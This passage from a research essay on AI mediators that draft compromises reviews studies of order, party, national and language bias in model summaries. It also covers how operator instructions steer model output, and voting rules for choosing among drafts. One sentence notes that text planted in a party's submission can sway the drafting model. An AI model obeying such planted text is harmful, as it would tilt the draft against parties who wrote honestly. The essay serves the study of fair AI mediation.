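The longer version evened out the scores for all three models, though with Claude Sonnet 4 part of the middle speakers' gain was matched by a drop in the first speaker's score. The simpler version made Phi-4's bias toward the last speaker much stronger. Dividing the work into steps can therefore add bias as well as remove it, so a mediator's operator would have to test the particular combination of model and steps.

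The Claude models also represented speeches by left-of-centre members more fully. Phi-4 showed the same tendency in its hierarchical summaries, but its ordinary summaries left out too many people to compare parties.

Cunningham and colleagues separately measured recall (how much of a speech reached the summary) and precision (how much of what the summary attributed to a speaker had support in the speech). The gap between parties was mainly in recall, as the summaries left out more of what the other parties said but did not misstate it more often. The researchers controlled for when people spoke but not for what they said, so left-of-centre speeches may also have been easier to summarise.

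Members who spoke languages other than English also tended to fare worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Hierarchical summaries brought no clear improvement. The translations may have lost some content, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The scoring tool is also less reliable for smaller languages. Language had a weaker effect than speaking order.

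A summary can reverse the apparent result of a debate by leaving out arguments, even if it misquotes nobody. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) propose detecting this by comparing the share of arguments that favour a proposal in the debate with the share in the summary. In their example, a quarter of the arguments in the debate support the proposal, but a bad summary omits the opposing arguments, which raises the share to 100%. The method depends on deciding which arguments support or attack which others. Experts agreed on only about 77% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched their final verdict on 74%.

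Other researchers have found little effect of order. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports minimal effects for 13 open models that summarised sets of news articles. Repetition may explain the difference. Articles about the same event share most of their facts, and many of Zhu's 1,000 opinions must have resembled one another. A model could skip the middle of such a list and still represent most of the people there, because others said the same thing at the beginning or end. In the parliamentary test, by contrast, a speaker got credit only if the summary attributed the point to that speaker. The farmers with the dry ford would have no one else to make their point, so Zhu's order test would be worth rerunning on the outliers alone.

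### Combining the opinions before writing

Another remedy is to stop the model that writes the text from deciding what to include. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews. A model first records whether each critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects, such as the plot and the pacing. A formula then finds the overall description with the smallest total distance from the individual reviews. Finally, a model puts that description into words.

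The researchers compared this with having the model read all the reviews and combine them itself. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, rated how well the summaries covered important and disputed opinions from 1 to 10. The weakest model, LLaMA-3B, improved from 1.45 to 6.89, and LLaMA-8B from 3.84 to 7.21. Stronger models did not improve, and GPT-5 fell from 7.03 to 6.88. GPT-5's score for showing that the critics disagreed also fell, from 6.66 to 5.13. The method is therefore useful mainly for an organisation that has to run a small model, perhaps to keep the parties' letters on its own computers.

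It is less clear whether the method protects minorities. Suppose nine critics like a film's pacing and one hates it. If the formula adds up the distances from each review, calling the pacing good scores 1 and calling it bad scores 9. The result is "good", as it would be in a majority vote, and the dissenter's view is lost before the model starts writing. Minimising the largest distance to any single critic would give the dissenter's view more weight.

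The list of aspects matters even more. If the river mediator records opinions only on summer draws, meters and costs, the data will omit the salt in Eastmouth's wells, whichever formula is then applied. But the list and the formula are both easy to inspect, so Eastmouth could at least object to them in advance, which it can't do when a model chooses what to include as it writes.

### Newer models

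Order bias may be fading as models improve, since GPT-5 showed almost none. It is less clear that newer models are better at distinguishing between people's reasons.

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. For each comment, the models recorded whether the writer supported the rule and named the main argument in a word or two. All four identified support correctly 93% to 96% of the time, but GPT-5.4 found an average of 237 different arguments and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 232, while Llama 3.3 found 162 and Mistral Medium only 137.

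Mistral had the highest accuracy on support but listed the fewest arguments. A mediator can thus count the two sides correctly while merging many of their reasons, and a test of the count would not reveal this. Longer lists aren't necessarily better, because a model may give one argument two names. Still, an operator who switched models could unknowingly change which arguments the parties see.

The models agreed much more when Najera and colleagues gave them 17 expert-written categories. The researchers think the categories suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, because a comment with an unusual argument had to go into one of them. They also had a person label 40 comments, look at the labels from all four models and revise. The person often wrote a description that no model had offered, so using several models may still miss what a careful reader would notice.

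### Minorities inside a party

Each town in the river case sends one letter, which already summarizes its residents' views. Arden's households may want more water while its anglers want the river left alone. If the council writes only about the households, the anglers' view will not reach a mediator that treats Arden as a single party.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether AI could represent the views inside political parties better than the parties' own press releases. AI agents spoke for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, each using a structured record of one lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, a party's agents stated positions in line with how the real lawmakers had voted. A mediator model drafted four short statements, which the agents rated and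 criticized. The mediator then used the best-rated statement and the criticisms to write new drafts, and the process continued for five rounds.

Gudiño-Rosero divided each party into factions according to how its members had voted. A statement covered a faction if the faction's agents gave it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. Coverage was the share of factions covered, so a faction of two people counted as much as a faction of five.

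The table gives the number of proposals on which the AI statements clearly covered more factions than the press release, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero. The last column shows how well the agents' ratings of press releases correlated with a model's ratings, which were based on what the same lawmakers had said about the proposals.

| Party | Clear improvement | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
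| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | not reported |

The AI statements did better in 47 of 62 cases, but no real lawmaker rated any of the texts. The Centre has one of the best results but also one of the lowest correlations, so its agents may have approved statements that the actual politicians would dislike. When Gudiño-Rosero replaced the agents' ratings with ones based on speeches, the Liberals' result fell from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7, though the AI statements still did better overall, in 29 of 42 cases.

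The comparison with the press releases also favored the mediator, which spent five rounds adapting its text to the agents who would score it. The parties wrote their press releases for voters and had good reason to hide their disagreements. Gudiño-Rosero reduced the mediator's advantage slightly by averaging the scores of all four drafts in a round instead of counting only the winner.

The Centre opposed a proposed climate fund, arguing in its press release that the fund would strain the budget and might require new taxes. The AI statement kept those points and added that the fund would duplicate existing programmes and put pressure on the cantons (Switzerland's regional governments). The extra coverage here consisted of more reasons for the same position. A Centre voter who wanted the fund would find no more support in the AI statement than in the press release.

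Adding a step between the members and the final text had mixed effects here too. When a mediator for each faction wrote a statement and passed it to the party's mediator, coverage improved for the Greens and The Centre but fell for the other parties tested.

### Why minorities did better in small groups

The Habermas Machine's first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them more weight. Zhu's summaries seem to represent minorities less well. The studies defined minorities differently and used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other. The procedures probably also contributed to the difference.

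The number of opinions is the most obvious factor, since the ten farmers wrote only 1% of what the mediator read. In Zhu and colleagues' study, average scores rose as batches grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off, and the gap for outliers was about as large with 300 opinions as with 1,000. These results don't show how much of the problem is due to the number of opinions, because averages mostly reflect common views and the gap wasn't reported for very small batches.

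Zhu's models also wrote each summary in one pass. With a critique round, the farmers could have pointed out that the draft omitted the ford.

Unlike the Habermas Machine's drafts, Zhu's summaries also did not have to win a simulated election. Such an election protects a small minority less as the group grows. A draft that ignores one person in a group of five risks losing a fifth of the votes, while a draft that ignores the farmers in a group of 1,000 risks losing only 1%.

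Selecting from several candidate statements may still help participants overall. Low and colleagues used two AI judges to compare ten ways of combining the opinions on their platform. Under both judges, the platform's usual method, which ranks candidate statements and chooses one by vote, represented participants best. A single pass with an instruction to be specific produced the most actionable statements, so an organiser who wants a text that officials can act on may have to accept one that represents fewer people.

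A text is also harder to check when it draws on a large group. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement based on 1,000 opinions might include views that nobody expressed.

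## Leanings a model brings from its training data, language and sources

A draft can contain something that no party wrote. It may be a useful new idea, but it may also come from a leaning in the AI system. Such a leaning can come from the text on which developers first trained the model, their later training on human ratings, the documents the model looks up while drafting, or the instructions from the convener (whoever runs the process).

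### Training text and human ratings

When the parties' letters leave a gap, a model tends to fill it with whatever was common in its training text. Suppose nobody in the river case has said how to share water in a dry summer. If most drought plans in the training text cut every user by the same percentage, the model may write that each upstream town will reduce its ordinary draw of 12.5 units by 20%. That leaves Eastmouth with 40 units when it needs 50, even though an equal percentage cut sounds fair.

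Later training could tilt the text the other way. If the raters liked answers that sounded environmentally responsible, the draft might open with "a shared duty to protect the river". That phrase would favor Eastmouth and make Arden's request for more water look like a threat.

Most research on these two origins concerns party politics. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares chatbots with base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Both kinds produced mostly left-leaning policy recommendations for the United States, but the base models' slant was generally milder. Some of the leaning therefore seems to come from the training text, and later training seems to add to it. Base models also follow requests less reliably, which may have made their answers less clear.

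*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a mild to strong left-leaning bias in most leading models. In one study, models' summaries of polarising news articles favoured the Democratic side, and summarising is closer to a mediator's work than answering a questionnaire is. The review also says that much of this research used poor methods. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) questions the consensus itself, partly because political neutrality has no clear definition from which to measure a deviation. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports conflicting results for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

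A model's left-right score would be of some use to citizens writing a joint statement on taxes, but very little use to the river towns, because neither side of a dispute over how much water to draw in summer is obviously the left.

### Developers' own tests

Developers can also use later training to reduce a leaning. Anthropic rewards its Claude models for answers that would not identify them as conservative or liberal. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as essays for and against a health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence.

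In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The top four are too close to rank. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the others with one, so the scores partly reflect differences in instructions.

An Anthropic model graded its own company's products, but GPT-5 reached the same verdict on 92% of individual pairs, while people doing a similar task agreed only 85% of the time. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A mediator could similarly acknowledge a party's concern politely but leave it out of the draft.

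OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on calm questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and angry liberal questions increased it most. Biased answers usually expressed personal opinions, covered only one side or amplified the user's anger.

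OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. Most of those answers aren't about politics, however, so the figure is a poor guide to bias in a system that handles only disputes. The result for charged questions is more relevant. If Eastmouth's clerk writes that her neighbours are poisoning children while the upstream towns send calm engineering reports, the difference in tone might affect the draft and could even help Eastmouth.

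Both companies tested mainly American politics, and each answer in Anthropic's test presented only one side. A model could write equally good essays for two opposing sides and still give one side more weight when combining them.

### Security Council votes

National leanings are easier to check, because researchers can compare a model's predictions with how countries voted. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), four models played each permanent member of the Security Council and voted on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. The table gives the number of votes against, averaged over three runs.

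| Country | Real votes | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 27 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 1 |

All four models simulated the Western members as more agreeable than they were, while GPT-4o mini simulated Russia and China as far more hostile than they were. Choi and colleagues call the first error a positive bias, but in mediation it could hurt the Western members. A mediator that overestimates how readily France will agree has less reason to offer France anything, and one that overestimates Russia's resistance may offer Russia more than it needs to. If the river mediator relied on simulated votes, a town would do best when the model predicted it was likely to vote no.

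The direction of the bias also depends on the question. When asked which member was more irresponsible, the models often chose the United States, although they had made it too cooperative in the voting test. *PowerBench* (2026), which tested 24 models on requests to shift power between countries, likewise found a bias in favor of the United States in one type of request and against it in two others.

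Stronger models predict votes better. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, beat all four models in the table on every country except Russia. *UNSC-Bench* (Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni, 2026) tested 26 models on 469 drafts from 1947 to 2025, and accuracy again rose with general ability. In a check of whether models did better on their home country, GPT-5 scored 0.68 out of 1 when it played China, while the best Chinese model scored 0.53.

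When Nangia and colleagues assigned no country, the main models they tested voted yes on 70% to 99% of the drafts, although 45% of those drafts had been vetoed. They conclude that the models match no permanent member. Their score gives rare "no" votes as much weight as common "yes" votes. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.26 to 0.29, about the same as a program that always voted yes, which would score 0.25 to 0.30. The test is unlikely to reveal a national preference in a model that approves nearly everything, so the result is weak evidence that the model has none. A habit of approval would also be a problem if the mediator had to judge whether its own draft was acceptable.

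In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models voted as delegates on 5,602 UN General Assembly roll calls from 1946 to 2012. All four tended to disagree with East Germany, and all but Gemini tended to disagree with China and North Korea.

In one test from *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) had four fairly small models write neutral headlines about the 66 failed Security Council drafts. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare these with headlines that deliberately showed a country as supportive or opposed. The neutral headlines were slightly closer to the opposed versions for Russia, by 0.018 to 0.037, and to the supportive versions for France, by 0.021 to 0.039.

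These small differences may not be bias. The models had the voting records, and Russia had opposed 32 of the drafts while France had opposed 15, so accurate headlines would show the same pattern. Another test has a similar weakness. The models had to guess which member had vetoed a resolution that had actually passed, and three of the four usually named Russia. That is a sensible guess, because Russia and the Soviet Union have cast more vetoes than any other member.

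### Languages, translations and dialects

Nangia and colleagues also gave several models the same drafts in four languages, using official UN translations where they could. When predicting American "no" votes, Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 0.69 in French, 0.61 in English, 0.30 in Chinese and 0.00 in Russian. DeepSeek V3.2 scored between 0.64 and 0.70 in all four languages. A convener who tested a mediator only in English could miss a failure as large as Kimi K2's. Lim and Röttger (2026) note in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* that there is still little evidence on how political biases vary across languages.

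The parties to one dispute may also write in different languages. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They changed only the language of the question. All the facts were too recent for the models to have learned in training.

When only the non-English article contained the answer, the five larger models, including GPT-5.5, found it about equally often whether the question was in English or in the article's language. Three small open models found it 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was in English. The researchers then added the missing fact to the English article with a name, number or date changed, so that the two articles conflicted. The answers then strongly tended to follow the article in the language of the question.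 Extra training reduced this effect by up to 61.5%.

Suppose Eastmouth's letter is in French, while the other letters and the convener's instructions are in English. If only Eastmouth mentions the salt, a good model will probably find it. But if Eastmouth says that salt enters the wells below 50 units and an upstream report gives 45, the draft is more likely to use 45.

English itself may also have an advantage. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models cited the relevant document more accurately when it was in English and the irrelevant one was not. *MLAIRE* (2026), however, found that models answered non-English questions better from a passage in the question's language than from an equivalent English passage. For a party writing in another language, the language of the convener's request may therefore matter as much as the language of the party's letter.

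Translating every letter into one language before drafting would remove the mismatch, but it could introduce errors, such as turning Eastmouth's "must" into "should". English translations also did not remove the language gap in the European Parliament study.

None of these experiments compared standard English with dialect, so they don't test the warning by Tessler and colleagues about people who write in non-standard English, but the risk is plausible. If a resident writes that the well "don't run sweet no more come July", the mediator has to work out that she means the water turns salty, and a paraphrase about "seasonal water quality" would omit the salt. Checking its understanding with her before drafting, as in the single-text procedure, would help.

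### Conflicting sources and repeated claims

A mediator may search for background documents, or receive far more of them from one party than from another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose between contradictory facts. They invented people, buildings and events so that the models could not already know the answers. They then gave each model two tables that differed in one detail and measured how naming the sources changed the probability of each answer.

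The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most usually picked an answer even when they could say that the question had no answer.

But repetition could overturn this ranking. The researchers set one government table against two identical tables from social media users:

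| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
| --- | --- |
| Two tables from two different users | 34 percentage points |
| Two tables from the same user | 30 points |
| One table naming both users | 6 points |

Repeating the text had nearly the same effect whether or not a second person supported it. Adding a second name without repeating the text had little effect. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training of one small model reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

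In the river case, all four upstream towns might send official reports that quote the same consultant, who thinks the wells are safe at 45 units. Eastmouth's clerk sends one letter that gives the figure as 50. The reports look more authoritative, and the consultant's figure appears four times. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest listing each factual claim once, with everyone who supports it and where they got it. The mediator would then see one consultant's estimate against Eastmouth's. Requests should still be counted by town, because four towns that want more water are four separate parties.

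These experiments used short tables and multiple-choice answers, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be in a long draft. The preference for official sources is reasonable in many cases, but it becomes unfair when the dispute is about whether the official figures are right, or when a small party can't afford to commission figures of its own.

Schuster and colleagues point to research by Dai and colleagues showing that political bias in the choice of sources strongly influences which news articles models cite. OpenAI's test of political bias left out web search, so a model could score well on it and still be biased as a mediator that looks up its own background material.

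### The convener's instructions

A convener can bias a draft toward one side with a single sentence. The best evidence comes from the social network X, where a button labelled "Explain this post" prompts Grok to give context. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok produced 1,170 statements, which another model classified.

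Of Grok's statements about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its statements about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4% were opposed. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Removing the instruction to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" eliminated about 20 of the 24 points of bias, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone reading the instructions might not have predicted its effect.

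The river convener might tell the mediator to "support regional growth", which favours the upstream towns fairly openly. Even a seemingly harmless instruction to "focus on the future" could lead the mediator to leave out Eastmouth's complaint about past neglect.

Adding a request for fairness may not cancel a slanted instruction. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. In one condition, the researchers told the models, in French, to answer as a Chinese patriot. In disputes between Britain and China, GPT-4o mini then chose China's account every time, even when it was also told to avoid bias. Llama 4 Maverick chose China's account 84% of the time, and the added instruction lowered that only to 74%. Few conveners would write anything so blatant, but the result is a reason to remove a slanted instruction instead of adding another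 to balance it.

### From a leaning to a tilted draft

A model that leans one way when asked for its opinion may still write an even draft when it has letters setting out every party's position, because it has less need to guess what each side wants. Ki and colleagues' results show that this protection is only partial, since the larger models used a fact from either language until another document contradicted it.

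Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a task closer to drafting. They asked nine models to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and counted only the edited posts that stayed on the writer's side. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, still moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models showed broadly similar patterns.

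Across models and topics, the opinions that models expressed directly had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias they added when editing, so those opinions accounted for only about 17% of the variation in that bias. The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but made people's posts about it less favourable. Testing a model's opinions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the texts it writes for other people.

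Small changes can also accumulate as people respond to one another's edited texts. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, each person gives weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to what they read from others. The AI changes an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, which moves it part of the way towards a fixed point *ν*. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, the final change in the average opinion is

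(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)] × the change from a single edit

Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, *ν* is 0.8, λ is 0.3 and *m* is 0.9. A single edit moves the average by 0.04. As people keep reading edited opinions, their own average moves by 0.028 after one round, 0.057 after three and eventually 0.076. In simulations on a real Twitter network, the final change was up to 8.9 times as large as the change from a single edit. I expect much less amplification in a mediation, because it has only a few critique rounds and a party with firm interests should be more stubborn than a typical social media user.

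An edited post has one author, who can notice if it no longer sounds like her. A compromise has several, and each expects to find some unfamiliar wording. Suppose the river draft says:

> The parties recognise the need to balance economic growth with protection of the environment.

Eastmouth wrote about its drinking water, but the sentence presents this as an environmental concern for the other towns to weigh against prosperity. No town is likely to object to the tone, and a test for heated language or missing parties would not detect the problem.

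No study seems to measure directly whether AI-written compromises lean towards particular political or national positions. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, built tests around the stages of a Security Council resolution, but in their drafting task the model only chooses a co-sponsor. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) scores how closely a compromise matches each of two views in empathy and uses the scores to guide the model towards balance, but a compromise could match both views equally in empathy and still contain terms that favour one side. The Habermas Machine trials could also have missed a slant common to every group's statements. It is therefore an inference that a model's measured leanings tilt the compromises it drafts, and the editing experiment is the strongest support for it.

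## Rules for choosing a text and the guarantees they give

A mediator that writes several drafts can discard the badly biased ones, as long as it has a good rule for choosing among the rest. This aggregation rule determines how much weight Eastmouth's strong objection gets against the milder preferences of four other towns. Mathematicians have compared such rules since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections with a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can always write another draft.

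### One set of scores, three winners

Suppose the river mediator has written three drafts, and each town rates them from 1 to 10.

| Draft | Each of the four upstream towns | Eastmouth | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 1 | 37 | 6,561 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 33 | 12,005 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 30 | 7,776 | 6 |

Write *u*ᵢ(*x*) for the score that party *i* gives draft *x*, and *n* for the number of parties. The mediator could choose the draft with the largest value of any of these:

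- sum rule: *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)
- product rule, also called Nash welfare: *u*₁(*x*) × *u*₂(*x*) × … × *u*ₙ(*x*)
- lowest-score rule: the smallest of *u*₁(*x*), *u*₂(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*)

Draft A wins under the sum rule, B under the product rule and C under the lowest-score rule. Moving from B to A raises the sum because the upstream towns gain eight points in total and Eastmouth loses four. But the product depends on proportional changes, and it falls because the move multiplies the upstream part by about 2.7 and divides Eastmouth's score by 5. The lowest-score rule considers only the least satisfied town, so C beats B even though four towns each lose a point and Eastmouth gains just one. The equal-approval standard that Stray and colleagues propose would also favour C.

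The sum and lowest-score rules make sense only if a 6 from Arden means the same as a 6 from Eastmouth. The product rule allows some differences in scoring. If Eastmouth's clerk halves all her scores, every product halves and the winner stays the same. But the product rule depends heavily on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 9, Eastmouth's score for A would be 0, so A's product would also be 0. Any town could rule out a draft by scoring it 0.

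Rankings avoid the problem of comparing scores by using only the order of each party's preferences. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, starts by comparing the drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats all the others wins. The upstream towns rank the drafts A, B, C and Eastmouth ranks them C, B, A, so A beats each of the others by four votes to one and wins. The ballots don't show that Eastmouth gave A the worst possible score.

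The method needs a further step when the pairwise results form a cycle, as they did when three towns were choosing a new source of water. Suppose nine residents vote on the same choices:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Reservoir | Pipeline | Wells |
| 3 | Wells | Reservoir | Pipeline |
| 2 | Pipeline | Wells | Reservoir |

The reservoir beats the pipeline 7–2, the pipeline beats the wells 6–3, and the wells beat the reservoir 5–4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by the winning votes in its weakest victory. The chain from the reservoir through the pipeline to the wells has a strength of six, and the wells' direct win over the reservoir has a strength of five, so the reservoir ranks above the wells. It also ranks above the pipeline, so it wins.

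### An early comparison with real groups

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind compared several of these rules in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Their system, the Habermas Machine's predecessor, chose the one of 16 candidate statements with the best predicted score for the group. One formula covers all the rules they tried:

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

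The number α sets how much inequality counts against a draft. At α = 0 the formula gives the average score, which picks the same winner as the sum. As α approaches 1 the result approaches the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest score. In the river case, A wins until α reaches about 0.6, B wins between about 0.6 and 8, and C wins above that. B is therefore the best choice for a wide range of attitudes to inequality, though neither the sum rule nor a vote by ranking would select it.

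Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules in either a group's average rating or the rating of its least satisfied member. They suggest that choosing by the average already took minorities into account, since it raised the lowest rating compared with using a single draft without selection.

Another possible reason is that the 16 drafts were too similar. The rules disagree over the river drafts because A, B and C divide the towns very differently. If a model writes 16 versions of roughly the same compromise, every rule will choose much the same text. Errors in the predicted ratings would also make differences between the rules harder to detect. The result is weak evidence that the rule doesn't matter, but it is a good reason to check how much the drafts vary before debating which rule to use.

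### What a party can gain by misreporting

A town that knows the rule and can guess the other towns' scores may do better by giving false ones. Every rule that uses scores is open to this in the river case:

| Rule | Winner with honest scores | One town's false report | New winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | A | Eastmouth gives B a 10 instead of a 5 | B, by 38 to 37 |
| Product | B | Arden gives both B and C a 1 | A, with 6,561 against 1,715 and 1,296 |
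| Lowest score | C | Arden gives C a 2 instead of a 6 | B, whose lowest score is 5 |

Under the lowest-score rule, Arden's lie gets it a draft it honestly rates 7 instead of one it rates 6, while Eastmouth gets a draft it rates 5 instead of 6. Arden can't get its favourite, A, this way because Eastmouth gave A a 1. Even if Arden gave both other drafts a 1, all three would tie. Any town can pretend to be the least satisfied, so the rule, which seems designed to help Eastmouth, protects it only while the other towns are honest.

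Under the sum rule, the upstream towns can respond to Eastmouth's exaggeration by exaggerating too. If two of them raise A from 9 to 10, A wins again by 39 to 38. Once everyone does this, most scores will be 1 or 10, and the ratings will be a poor measure of how strongly anyone feels.

Rankings limit this kind of exaggeration because Eastmouth can rank A no lower than last. In the river case, no town can gain from a false ranking, because the upstream towns already get their favourite and Eastmouth loses four to one whatever ranking it submits.

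Voters can still gain by lying about their order of preference. Two of the residents, for example, prefer the pipeline, then the wells, then the reservoir. If they vote honestly, the reservoir wins. If both falsely put the wells first and the pipeline second, the wells beat both the pipeline and the reservoir 5–4, and the two residents get their second choice instead of their last. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, any ranking rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes reward a false ballot, unless one voter decides everything.

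A town that wants to manipulate a simulated election has to misstate its position in its letter, without knowing whether the preference predictor will interpret the letter as intended. Text planted in a submission can also sway the model that writes the drafts. Gudiño-Rosero studied this risk with data from a British deliberation.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

Even with honest ballots, the Schulze method gave Eastmouth the draft it likes least. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the method is poorly suited to finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override a minority. They note that the weight minorities received in the Habermas Machine trials was an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee any weight to a dissenter in a particular group.

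Their alternative gives every group a veto that grows with its size. A group with a share *s* of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − *s* of the possible drafts to it. For instance, a group with 30% of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible drafts to it. The drafts that no group can block make up the proportional veto core.

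A simple way to find such a draft is to write one more draft than there are voters and have each voter in turn strike out the remaining draft they like least. The last one left wins. With five towns, the mediator would write six drafts. Suppose the upstream towns all rank the six in the same order, with A first, and Eastmouth ranks A last. Eastmouth strikes out A, the upstream towns strike out the four drafts they like least, and their second choice wins, whatever order the towns go in.

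This protection depends on having enough drafts. If the mediator writes only A, B and C, Eastmouth can't block A. As a fifth of the voters, it would need to prefer more than four-fifths of the drafts to A, but it prefers only B and C, which are two-thirds of them. In the Habermas Machine's groups of five, the same rule would let a lone dissenter block the three candidates they rank lowest of the 16 in the simulated election, but none of the four statements in the real vote.

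The Habermas Machine's developers chose the Schulze method partly because it is clone-proof, which means that adding copies of a draft doesn't change the result. Chooi and colleagues think this can be a disadvantage. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under Schulze, just as it would against a single neutral statement. With a proportional veto, even a small minority can block the insult, because they prefer the other 99 statements.

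To see how often ordinary rules leave a group with grounds for a veto, researchers had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and rank 100 statements on each of six topics. Each rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. They then calculated how far they would have to raise the threshold for a veto before no group could block the chosen statement. On abortion, the average increase needed was 0.0008 for a veto rule, 0.0108 for Schulze and 0.0865 for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. On every topic, plurality voting did worse than picking a statement at random.

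The Schulze method's score is more than ten times the veto rule's but still only about one percentage point. The method could badly override a minority, but it rarely did in these simulations. A mediator's drafts may be less varied than 20 statements written from the viewpoints of 20 people, which could make the result worse.

The more worrying result came from GPT models that wrote a new common-ground statement instead of choosing an existing one. They did well with a mixed group of voters on abortion and badly with conservatives:

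| Source of the statement on abortion | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto rule, choosing among 20 statements | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model that read the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model that read descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| A statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

In a study by Chooi and colleagues, a model read 20 conservative voters' statements and wrote a common-ground text that those voters could block more easily than one chosen at random. The researchers had expected models to have trouble with such a group, because developers train them to suit the general population. All the voters were simulated, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people. The result is still a good reason to have parties vote on a draft, even when the model has read everything they wrote.

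### A slate instead of a single text

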